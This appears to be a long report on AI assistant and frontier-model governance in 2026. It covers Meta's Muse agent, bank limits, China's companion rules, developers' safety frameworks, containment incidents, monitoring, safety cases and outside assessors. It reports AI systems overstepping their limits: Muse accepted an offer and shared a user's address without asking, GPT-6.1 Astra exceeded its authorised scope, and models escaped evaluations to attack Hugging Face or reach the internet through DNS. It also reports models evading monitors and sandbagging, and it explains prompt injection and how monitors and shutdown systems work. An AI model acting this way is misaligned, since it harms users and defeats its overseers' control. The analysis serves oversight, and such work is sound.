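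The gap could close quickly. Meta is building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people with Muse over the next few years, and its worldwide launch is limited mainly by computing power. Cost therefore limits the spread of assistants now, and that cost will fall whether or not assistants become safer.

People have good reasons to want a personal assistant. In Toyo Keizai's *ニューヨーク･タイムズ記者がメタのAIエージェント｢ミューズ｣を使って見えたこと*, a New York Times reporter describes giving Muse, Meta's AI agent, access to a bank account and email for two weeks. Muse found and cancelled two duplicate subscriptions and got a $44.99 refund for an expired newspaper trial.

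### The keyboard sale

In late September Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without telling Robb, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when the buyer arrived that night.

The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) traces the disclosure of Robb's address to an "always allow" permission he granted when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile. He had assumed Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or sharing his address. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes this as a gap between permitting a task and approving each action within it. Vetting Robb, as developers do with users of their security models, would not have helped, because he was an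 honest user with an ordinary request.

### One fault, millions of users

Copies of one AI system can all make the same mistake at once, unlike human assistants, who make different mistakes on different days. Suppose an assistant fails each user badly on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, Muse's 2.5 million daily users would suffer about 2,500 a day, and banks and help desks could plan for that. If the failures share a cause, such as a faulty update, the same average could mean none for almost three years and then 2.5 million in one day, which no help desk could handle.

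A security flaw in a personal assistant can also affect many users at once. In September an outside researcher reported a flaw in Muse that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, the simulated computer on Meta's servers where Muse keeps that user's emails and files. Meta gave the flaw the third-highest of five severity ratings, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Two months later, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that one malicious web page could expose a user's private chats. An attacker can use the same page against anyone whose assistant visits it.

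Assistants that work as intended could also cause a financial shock. US current accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. If millions of assistants moved their users' savings in the same week, the users would gain, but banks would lose cheap deposits that they use to make loans. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

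### Private access, influence and dependence

Outsiders can test a public chatbot by asking it questions, but they can't see what an assistant does with one person's inbox. Robb's screenshots showed what Muse had written, but no one could explain why it had treated the pickup as approved without Meta's records or Robb's settings.

Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech points out that an assistant with access to a user's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who never agreed to that. Disconnecting the assistant from the inbox stops further reading, but the user must also wipe its memory to remove what it has already read, and may not be able to find out what the developer has stored.

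An assistant's advice can influence what people buy and believe. Shopping is the most common use of Muse, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on purchases that Muse arranges. Suppose two equally good hotels cost $200 and only one pays a 5% fee. Meta earns $10 if Muse books that one and nothing if it books the other. An assistant that summarises the news also influences which stories its user sees. A user can rarely tell whether the advice was biased, because other users have different histories, but researchers could create test users with identical histories and compare the recommendations they get. The fees were still only a plan in October, so they are a reason to test Muse but don't show that it favours any business.

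Assistants are also beginning to deal with other companies' systems, and will soon deal with each other. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* cites Axios reporting that some have phoned bank call centres. Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios* reports that Meta plans a "Muse network" in which users' assistants work together. On another of Robb's listings, Muse suggested that he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. A buyer's assistant could try different wordings on thousands of sellers' assistants and reuse the one that revealed the lowest price.

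A more serious risk is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, such as an email. If one assistant obeys a hidden instruction to forward the email, the recipient's assistant may do the same.

Finally, an assistant is hard to withdraw once people depend on it. When the US government made Anthropic suspend Mythos 5, the customers were mostly professional teams with other tools. If Meta suspended Muse after finding a fault, people who relied on it to pay their bills might miss payments. That gives a developer a reason to leave a faulty system running. A fallback mode that could still read messages and give reminders, but not send messages or make payments, would make it easier to suspend the dangerous functions.

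### Limits on what an assistant may do

A developer can give everyone an assistant and still limit what each assistant can do.

| Limit | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Sending, paying or deleting | The assistant can still absorb private data |
| Confirmation before an action | Messages and payments the user didn't want | People approve without reading |
| Spending cap | Large losses for one user | Small losses add up across many users |
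| Expiry date | Forgotten permissions that stay open | People renew automatically |
| Log of actions | Hidden mistakes | It helps only afterwards, and only if someone reads it |
| Weaker model for routine work | Use of dangerous skills that the task doesn't need | It may be easier to trick |

Muse already has several of these limits. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a second agent, Sentinel, that runs separately on the same virtual machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can use a password without seeing it, and it keeps a record of its actions for the user. Axios's *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that users can let Muse read without letting it write, or restrict a permission to one service, transaction or period.

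Asking users to confirm an assistant's actions works only if the assistant asks rarely. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving by reflex. Suppose an assistant asks 40 times a day and makes one dangerous request a month. The user has to spot one bad request among 1,200. If the assistant asks only about payments, new recipients and personal details, perhaps twice a day, the user has to spot one among 60. Robb's case shows the opposite error of asking too rarely, since one "always allow" covered both answering questions about a keyboard and revealing where he lived.

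A weaker model does not necessarily make the assistant much worse. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* describes GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in September, as five times cheaper than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, almost as advanced, and better at following instructions. For sorting email, following instructions matters more than extra skill at finding software flaws.

### Limits that banks impose

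A limit is stronger when the assistant can't override it. If a user tells an assistant to spend no more than $50, the limit works only if the assistant obeys. A separate checker such as Sentinel is better, though it may also make mistakes. A bank that refuses any payment above $50 enforces the limit whether or not the assistant obeys.

In October banks began to use this power. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab blocked outside assistants from logging in with customers' passwords, while continuing or preparing to offer read-only connections. They did this partly for security, because a bank can't distinguish an assistant using a customer's password from the customer. The assistant gets the same permissions, and its actions aren't logged separately. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy so that its agents can identify themselves. The banks also had a commercial reason, because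 they would lose deposits if assistants moved customers' savings. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own service for moving idle cash.

Wells Fargo allowed assistants but changed its terms so that any transaction an assistant makes counts as authorised by the customer. This protects the bank and gives it less reason to prevent mistakes. A customer can't inspect Muse's code or change its safeguards. A fairer rule would make the developer pay when its assistant exceeds a recorded permission, and make the bank pay when the bank ignores a cap. Bank of America is working on liability rules with developers.

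### A worked example: email and payments

If a user wants an assistant to manage email and household bills, the developer and the bank could widen its permissions in four stages. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | The assistant may | Condition to advance | Condition to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Read email and balances, list bills, suggest replies | 30 days and 200 suggestions without a serious error | It follows an instruction hidden in a test email |
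| 2. Prepare | Draft messages and payments, which the user sends | 200 drafts without a wrong recipient, amount or disclosure | The user approves a mistake that the developer planted as a test |
| 3. Act within caps | Answer known contacts and pay existing payees, up to $50 a payment and $200 a month | Three months in which the log matches the bank statement | It tries to get around a cap, or a payment is missing from the log |
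| 4. Act more widely | Write to new contacts and pay up to $500 a month, with the user confirming each new payee | No wider stage; permission expires every 90 days unless the user renews it | Money reaches an unconfirmed payee, or the developer replaces the model |

When a stop condition occurs, the assistant goes back to read-only access until someone finds the cause. The planted mistakes in stage 2 test the user as well as the assistant, since a user who approves everything provides no protection. No real payment may go out during these tests.

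Suppose a fraudster emails a $45 invoice that seems to come from the user's plumber but gives a new account number. In stage 1 the assistant lists the bill, and the user loses the $45 only if they pay it themselves. In stage 2 the assistant prepares the payment, and a hurried user may approve it. In stage 3 the bank refuses the payment because the account isn't on the user's list of existing payees. In stage 4 the bank asks the user to confirm the new account, and could hold the money for a day while the user phones the plumber. For this fraud, stage 3 is safer than stage 2 even though the assistant has more freedom, because the bank's check doesn't depend on the user's attention.

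One user's record is too short to show that errors are very rare. By the 3/*n* calculation, 200 drafts without an error rule out only error rates above about 1.5%. The developer therefore needs to pool results from many users before offering a stage to anyone, and each user can then decide whether to accept it.

The caps don't protect against a fault that all the assistants share either. If 10 million users reached stage 3 and a bad update made every assistant spend its user's full monthly allowance, they would spend $2 billion in total. Much of it would go to genuine payees, who could refund it, but sorting out 10 million accounts would take a long time. If the developer opened stage 3 to 1% of users first, those users could lose at most $20 million in a month. The developer could also suspend payments automatically if thousands of assistants suddenly started paying the same account.

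### Privacy against monitoring

Someone has to see results to pool them, and Meta plans to reduce what it can see. Fast Company Middle East reports that a version called Muse Confidential VM will encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the user's conversations, and that the user, not Meta, will hold the key.

The argument for privacy is strong because an assistant's records can reveal someone's health, debts and relationships, and can include other people's letters. A company that can read these records can also leak them, hand them to a government or use them for its own purposes. According to Exame's *Por que OpenAI, Apple e Meta estão de olho nos agentes pessoais* (2026), Meta trains its models on Muse conversations after removing critical identifying details, unless users opt out.

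The argument for monitoring is that people can't correct failures they don't see. If no one can examine what assistants do, a fault may continue until enough users complain, and users can't complain about a disclosure they never notice. Fraudsters can use assistants too, and if Meta can't read what is on the machine, it can't see what they are doing either.

Some monitoring is possible without anyone reading the records. A checker inside the encrypted machine could count blocked payments or hidden instructions and send only the totals to the developer. After an incident, the user could release the relevant part of the log. This would catch familiar failures but miss new kinds, which people usually discover by reading the records. Developers could recruit paid volunteers who agree to full monitoring, though they may use their assistants differently from other users.

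How much privacy is reasonable depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant with read-only access can be almost entirely private, because it has few ways to harm anyone outside the machine. Small payments to existing payees leave a record at the bank anyway. An assistant that runs a frontier model, writes to strangers and executes code can do serious harm before any bank notices. A developer that can't monitor such an assistant should withhold some of those permissions.

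### China's rules on human-like AI services

China has regulated a different danger, emotional dependence on AI companions. Five government agencies published interim measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Companies must warn users against excessive use and intervene when they detect addictive behaviour. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that the measures also ban content that fosters dependence at the expense of real relationships, and ban training on sensitive conversations. Article 19 requires companies to give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

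Three large companies withdrew their AI companions, although the measures didn't ban them. Tencent removed the feature from its Yuanbao app in June. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, which has over 300 million monthly users, followed in July. Doubao let users export their conversations until 15 October, when it would delete them. Qwen's users lost access to their old conversations, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026).

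Regulation was probably the main cause, since three rivals acted within weeks of the same deadline, but it may not have been the only one. Doubao's notice cited "product adjustment", and an analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) suggested that the companies also wanted to spend less on features that made little money. Some users objected to losing long-term companions, which showed the kind of attachment that had worried the regulators.

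The measures target services that offer sustained emotional interaction. They exempt workplace and productivity agents, so an assistant that pays bills could continue to operate. The measures also didn't remove AI companions from the market. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app.

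## Do the companies' own rules hold models back?

China's government set the deadline that led three companies to withdraw their AI companions, but governments have intervened in few releases of frontier models. The developer therefore usually decides whether to release a model, under rules it has written itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such rules, often called safety frameworks. In 2026 OpenAI voluntarily stopped training its strongest models twice and withheld another from the public. But both training stops came after a model had escaped the environment meant to contain it, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

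### What OpenAI's rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability that could lead to harm on that scale and sets two thresholds in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work of making a biological threat without human intervention |
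| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and writes working exploits without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

At the High level, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The April 2025 version does not specify what safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

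To decide whether to release a model, OpenAI staff first run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses, so that the scores reflect what a determined attacker could get from it. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper study, such as having experts try to misuse the model. The panel then reviews a second report, on the safeguards, and can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose narrower conditions. Programmes such as Daybreak fit into the framework because vetting users is one of the safeguards OpenAI can rely on.

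OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the panel's members for one-year terms. He or his designee also makes the final decision, and can do so without consulting the panel. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

OpenAI can also change its rules. Before it updated its framework in April 2025, it had promised not to release any model above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

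This exception could matter more as open-weight models improve. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so one that reached the High level could give OpenAI grounds to relax its own rules. OpenAI could then easily stay more protective than that model's developer. The requirement not to raise the overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI also judges whether it has met that requirement.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. It applies to smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Under the newer framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, but the company does not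 give a number for that level. OpenAI must publish important changes to the newer framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

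A serious argument for this change is that if one company pauses and a less careful one continues, the pause may only change who builds the dangerous model first. But Anthropic might rarely have the lead the new condition requires. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. If two companies each wait for a clear lead before pausing, neither will pause while they are level, which is also when competition gives them the most reason to cut corners.

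Google DeepMind's framework uses alert thresholds, which are test results that warn of a dangerous ability. In the 2025 version, reaching one triggered a response plan that internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council had to approve. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, high-risk cases went to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The trust is further from management than OpenAI's advisory panel, but Anthropic could still rewrite its own policy.

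*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in the twelve policies could have scored 52%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the level of ability at which they would pause development.

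These scores measure companies' written commitments, and companies can behave better or worse than they promise. Anthropic, for example, weakened its written commitment in February but later delayed training its next model.

### The Hugging Face attack and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

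The attack fell far short of the severe harm that OpenAI's framework covers, but OpenAI still cut back its work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI first stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

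On 7 August OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber abilities. It let some Astra training and tests continue where they met its new security standards, but kept many others paused. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on how one reads it. Read strictly, it required OpenAI to stop work on Astra on 7 August, when the company began treating the model as possibly Critical. But the framework allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and the company could argue that its new standards met this condition. The April 2025 text contains no standard that outsiders could use to check that argument. OpenAI also wrote there that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical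 level.

OpenAI reported that the new controls caused significant costs and delays to its research. The company now checked models' internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and passed suspicious cases to automated investigators. This monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run those models.

### The September stop

On 20 September a model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model used DNS queries to contact an outside chatbot and that OpenAI's monitor detected it.

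OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

This incident went better than the one in July. A monitor inside OpenAI detected the problem, whereas in July the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. OpenAI also stopped training, which the April 2025 framework didn't require. When OpenAI has evidence that a safeguard isn't working, the framework requires it to check the evidence and review the safeguards.

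The incident also exposed a weakness in the August repairs, because a model got through networks that OpenAI had spent weeks tightening. By November, the company was continuously testing its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape.

### How OpenAI can stop a model in training

Deciding to stop a model is of little use if staff cannot find and shut down every job that runs it. OpenAI's researchers start many kinds of jobs, and their code changes often. In November OpenAI announced a central system, Control Room, that can stop any of these jobs.

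Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how Control Room stops a research job. Each job gets an identification number. Before a model answers a request from the job, the software running the model checks that the job has Control Room's permission to continue. If a monitor or a member of staff has stopped the job, Control Room refuses permission, and the model produces nothing more for it. Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of requesting a new one for every answer. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses every request.

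Detection takes longer than the shutdown. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, its systems should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the model can run for an hour and 35 seconds after the first warning sign. A monitor that triggers the shutdown automatically would be much faster.

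An hour is short compared with the roughly 15 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically took in AISI's hardest simulated network. But a model that already has a password could copy a file in seconds, and none of these targets helps if the monitor misses the first sign.

### Safety cases

OpenAI now links every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers developed the method for safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to AI, focusing mainly on internal deployment, and argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

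A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to give positive reasons for thinking the work is safe before it goes ahead. With capability thresholds, the developer adds stronger safeguards once tests show that the model is dangerous.

A simple safety case for a training run might start with the claim that the model can't cause serious harm outside the company. The developer could support it with three arguments: the model has no route to the internet, a monitor would detect an attempt to find one, and staff could stop the model before it did damage. Each argument needs evidence, such as the results of escape tests, the share of planted attacks the monitor catches, and measurements of how long a shutdown takes.

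The September incident would have disproved the first argument and supported the second. A good safety case would therefore state in advance what the developer will do if one of its arguments fails. Here, the developer could stop training until it had closed the route and searched for similar ones. The second argument would need testing against a model that hides its actions, since OpenAI's monitors caught far less when it told Astra to avoid detection.

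OpenAI does not claim to meet this standard. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in ways that make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

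The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some concrete measures from OpenAI's guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and should set a level of ability to recognize tests at which they block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. Developers should also keep records that no person or model can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and other rules govern internal and external deployment.

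In the nuclear industry, a company submits its safety case to a regulator that can reject it. OpenAI describes a system in which it approves its own safety cases. Staff still have to write down their reasoning, which makes it easier for a colleague or an outside assessor to find a mistake, but finding one doesn't give that person the power to stop the work.

### Models that work only inside the company

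After training, OpenAI's staff can use a model before anyone outside the company has access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed environments, internal deployment for practical work, and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

Models get much more access at the second stage. IT之家 reports that OpenAI employees can let them reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. A sealed environment can't offer much protection there, because the model needs those connections to do its job. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's own behaviour, limits on its permissions and live monitoring. It monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

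A model used only by a company's employees can still do consequential work. It could write the filters for a public product, choose training examples for its successor or repair the software that monitors other models. If it did any of this work badly, deliberately or not, the effects could reach people who had never used it.

Companies already give models much of this work. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the exact figure is uncertain. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes researchers' concern that leading companies may be nearing the point where AI builds stronger AI without people.

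OpenAI's written rules cover internal use unevenly. The Preparedness Framework applies to an important new agent even if OpenAI deploys it only internally. For a model with High cyber ability, OpenAI must have safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, but the framework doesn't define "large-scale". For a model with High self-improvement ability, the framework's main table lists only security controls, although another provision calls for a report on misbehaviour safeguards when a model is High in any area. OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

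That legal framework also has risk levels for loss of control, though OpenAI describes these levels as exploratory. At the second of three levels, a model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection by several methods. Astra evaded some of OpenAI's monitors but not others, so reasonable assessors could disagree about whether it belongs at that level. OpenAI makes the official judgement.

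Anthropic has set a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve its successors. That is longer than the three days Apollo Research had to study Astra before Astra's release. Twelve weeks passed between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the wait would take up a sixth of such an interval. How much the wait improves safety depends on how hard people look for problems during those days, and on whether Anthropic extends it when they find one.

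Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest part of training, by at least six weeks. The delay limits danger earlier than a release rule can, because a model that doesn't exist yet can't escape, leak or help build another. It also gives safety staff more time with the existing model. Both measures are voluntary, so Anthropic could shorten the wait or start the next run sooner if a competitor got ahead.

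### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November the company cited Astra as an example of a model it was holding back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company refusing to release a model because of the model's own conduct. Restricting some functions, as OpenAI had done with GPT-6 Astra, would have done little to help, because GPT-6.1 Astra could still have entered systems it was not supposed to access while working for an honest customer with full permission to use it.

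The decision probably lost OpenAI fewer sales than it might seem, because customers who wanted a new model could buy the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. A company with only one new model to sell would find it harder to hold that model back.

OpenAI has not published a rule for how often is too often for a model to stray. It offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted customers even though the model sometimes went beyond its authorised targets in a test. The case differs from that of GPT-6.1 Astra, because GPT-5.6-Cyber went to a small group of specialists and OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public. But if OpenAI published a limit for each kind of user, outsiders could predict its next decision and notice if it relaxed its standard.

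A company that shelves a model's public release may still use the model internally. Under OpenAI's three stages, a model can pass the review for internal deployment and fail the one for release. This makes sense if internal monitoring is much stronger, but a model used internally could also do more damage because employees have access to code and infrastructure. A company that withholds a model should therefore say whether its staff still use it, and for what.

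### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Company reviews are hard to trust when the same company tests the model, judges the results and sells the model. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

OpenAI already had some experience of this. Two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation had investigated the Hugging Face attack. They first had two days on site and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing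 key details.

In October METR proposed a broader arrangement, in which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
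| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether monitors would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second study still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
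| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each study needs. Among the assessors, Apollo has a team of six for four months, while Transluce has six weeks, with a longer study planned for early 2027.

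In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi lists the four claims that Apollo will test: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that hard tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim already looks doubtful, given how much sandbagging Astra could hide from a monitor that read only its reasoning. Testing the third could produce the most useful new evidence, since internal records cover real work that outsiders normally don't see.

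Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is useful because readers would at least know that something was missing.

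The agreements still give assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had narrow remits, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. Access to employees matters because they know which problems never reached an official report. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, so an employee with a complaint about management would have good reason not to approach Apollo.

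Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. Thezvi is more positive about the assessors and their projects, but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is the most important gap for a safety framework that binds only the company that wrote it. For example, an assessor could rate a monitor excellent without learning that management had ignored one of its alerts.

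OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This defence has some support. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will have a total of roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three Hugging Face investigators. They will also see training records that outside evaluators seldom see.

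Altman promised access like an employee's, and the meaning of that phrase was fairly clear before any standards existed. The agreements are closer to four research projects with unusually good access. They may reveal serious faults, but OpenAI has not said that the assessors can stop a training run or delay a release.

### The three dismissed employees

The dispute over access sharpened in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases. Thezvi reports that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information connected with outside safety work.

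In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the rules as they understood them. They write that the Hugging Face investigation needed close contact with outsiders while OpenAI was still developing its policies. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Their account doesn't settle whether OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them.

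Even if the dismissals were justified, they could weaken OpenAI's rules. Safety staff are often the first to know when a company departs from its framework, and the Preparedness Framework gives every employee a way to report violations. If employees can't tell which conversations with assessors might cost them their jobs, they will probably say less. The three asked OpenAI to publish clear rules for working with outside organisations, which would address this problem without exposing trade secrets.

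After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. The company has said it hopes to expand the programme, so the next agreements will test that accusation better than the first four.

### What the rules have stopped

OpenAI's main decisions can be compared with the text of its April 2025 framework.

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | What the text required | What followed |
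|---|---|---|---|
| August pause in reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible Critical rating | A halt at the Critical level until OpenAI specified safeguards | Training resumed under new controls |
| September stop | A model in training reached the internet | A review of the safeguards | Training resumed after 11 days without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | The model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Adequate safeguards, with no numerical limit | OpenAI was still holding it back in November |

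The rules have delayed work by weeks and kept at least one model off the market for longer, but they have not led any of the three companies to give up a line of research permanently. The September stop is the best evidence that OpenAI will accept a setback its published rules did not clearly require. It is weaker evidence that the rules themselves hold the company back, since a company that does more than its rules require under pressure could do less once the pressure ends.

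Some of that pressure comes from staff. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and a company that depends on scarce researchers can't easily ignore that many. The Hugging Face attack added to the pressure by making OpenAI's internal security a public issue. Governments also apply pressure. OpenAI linked its embedded assessments to the voluntary White House accord it had signed, and California sued the company in November, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control.

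Competition can weaken the companies' rules, because Anthropic's new condition for pausing, OpenAI's exception for a competitor's release and DeepSeek's rule for withholding weights all depend on what other developers do. Each may be reasonable for a company acting alone, but together they mean that one careless developer could loosen the restrictions at several others unless someone with authority over all of them sets a minimum standard.

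## What can the US government do now?

The US government could set a minimum standard for most of these companies, since nearly all the leading ones are American. But no federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The government still restricted two releases in June 2026. An export-control order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days, and a White House request led OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

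### Executive Order 14409

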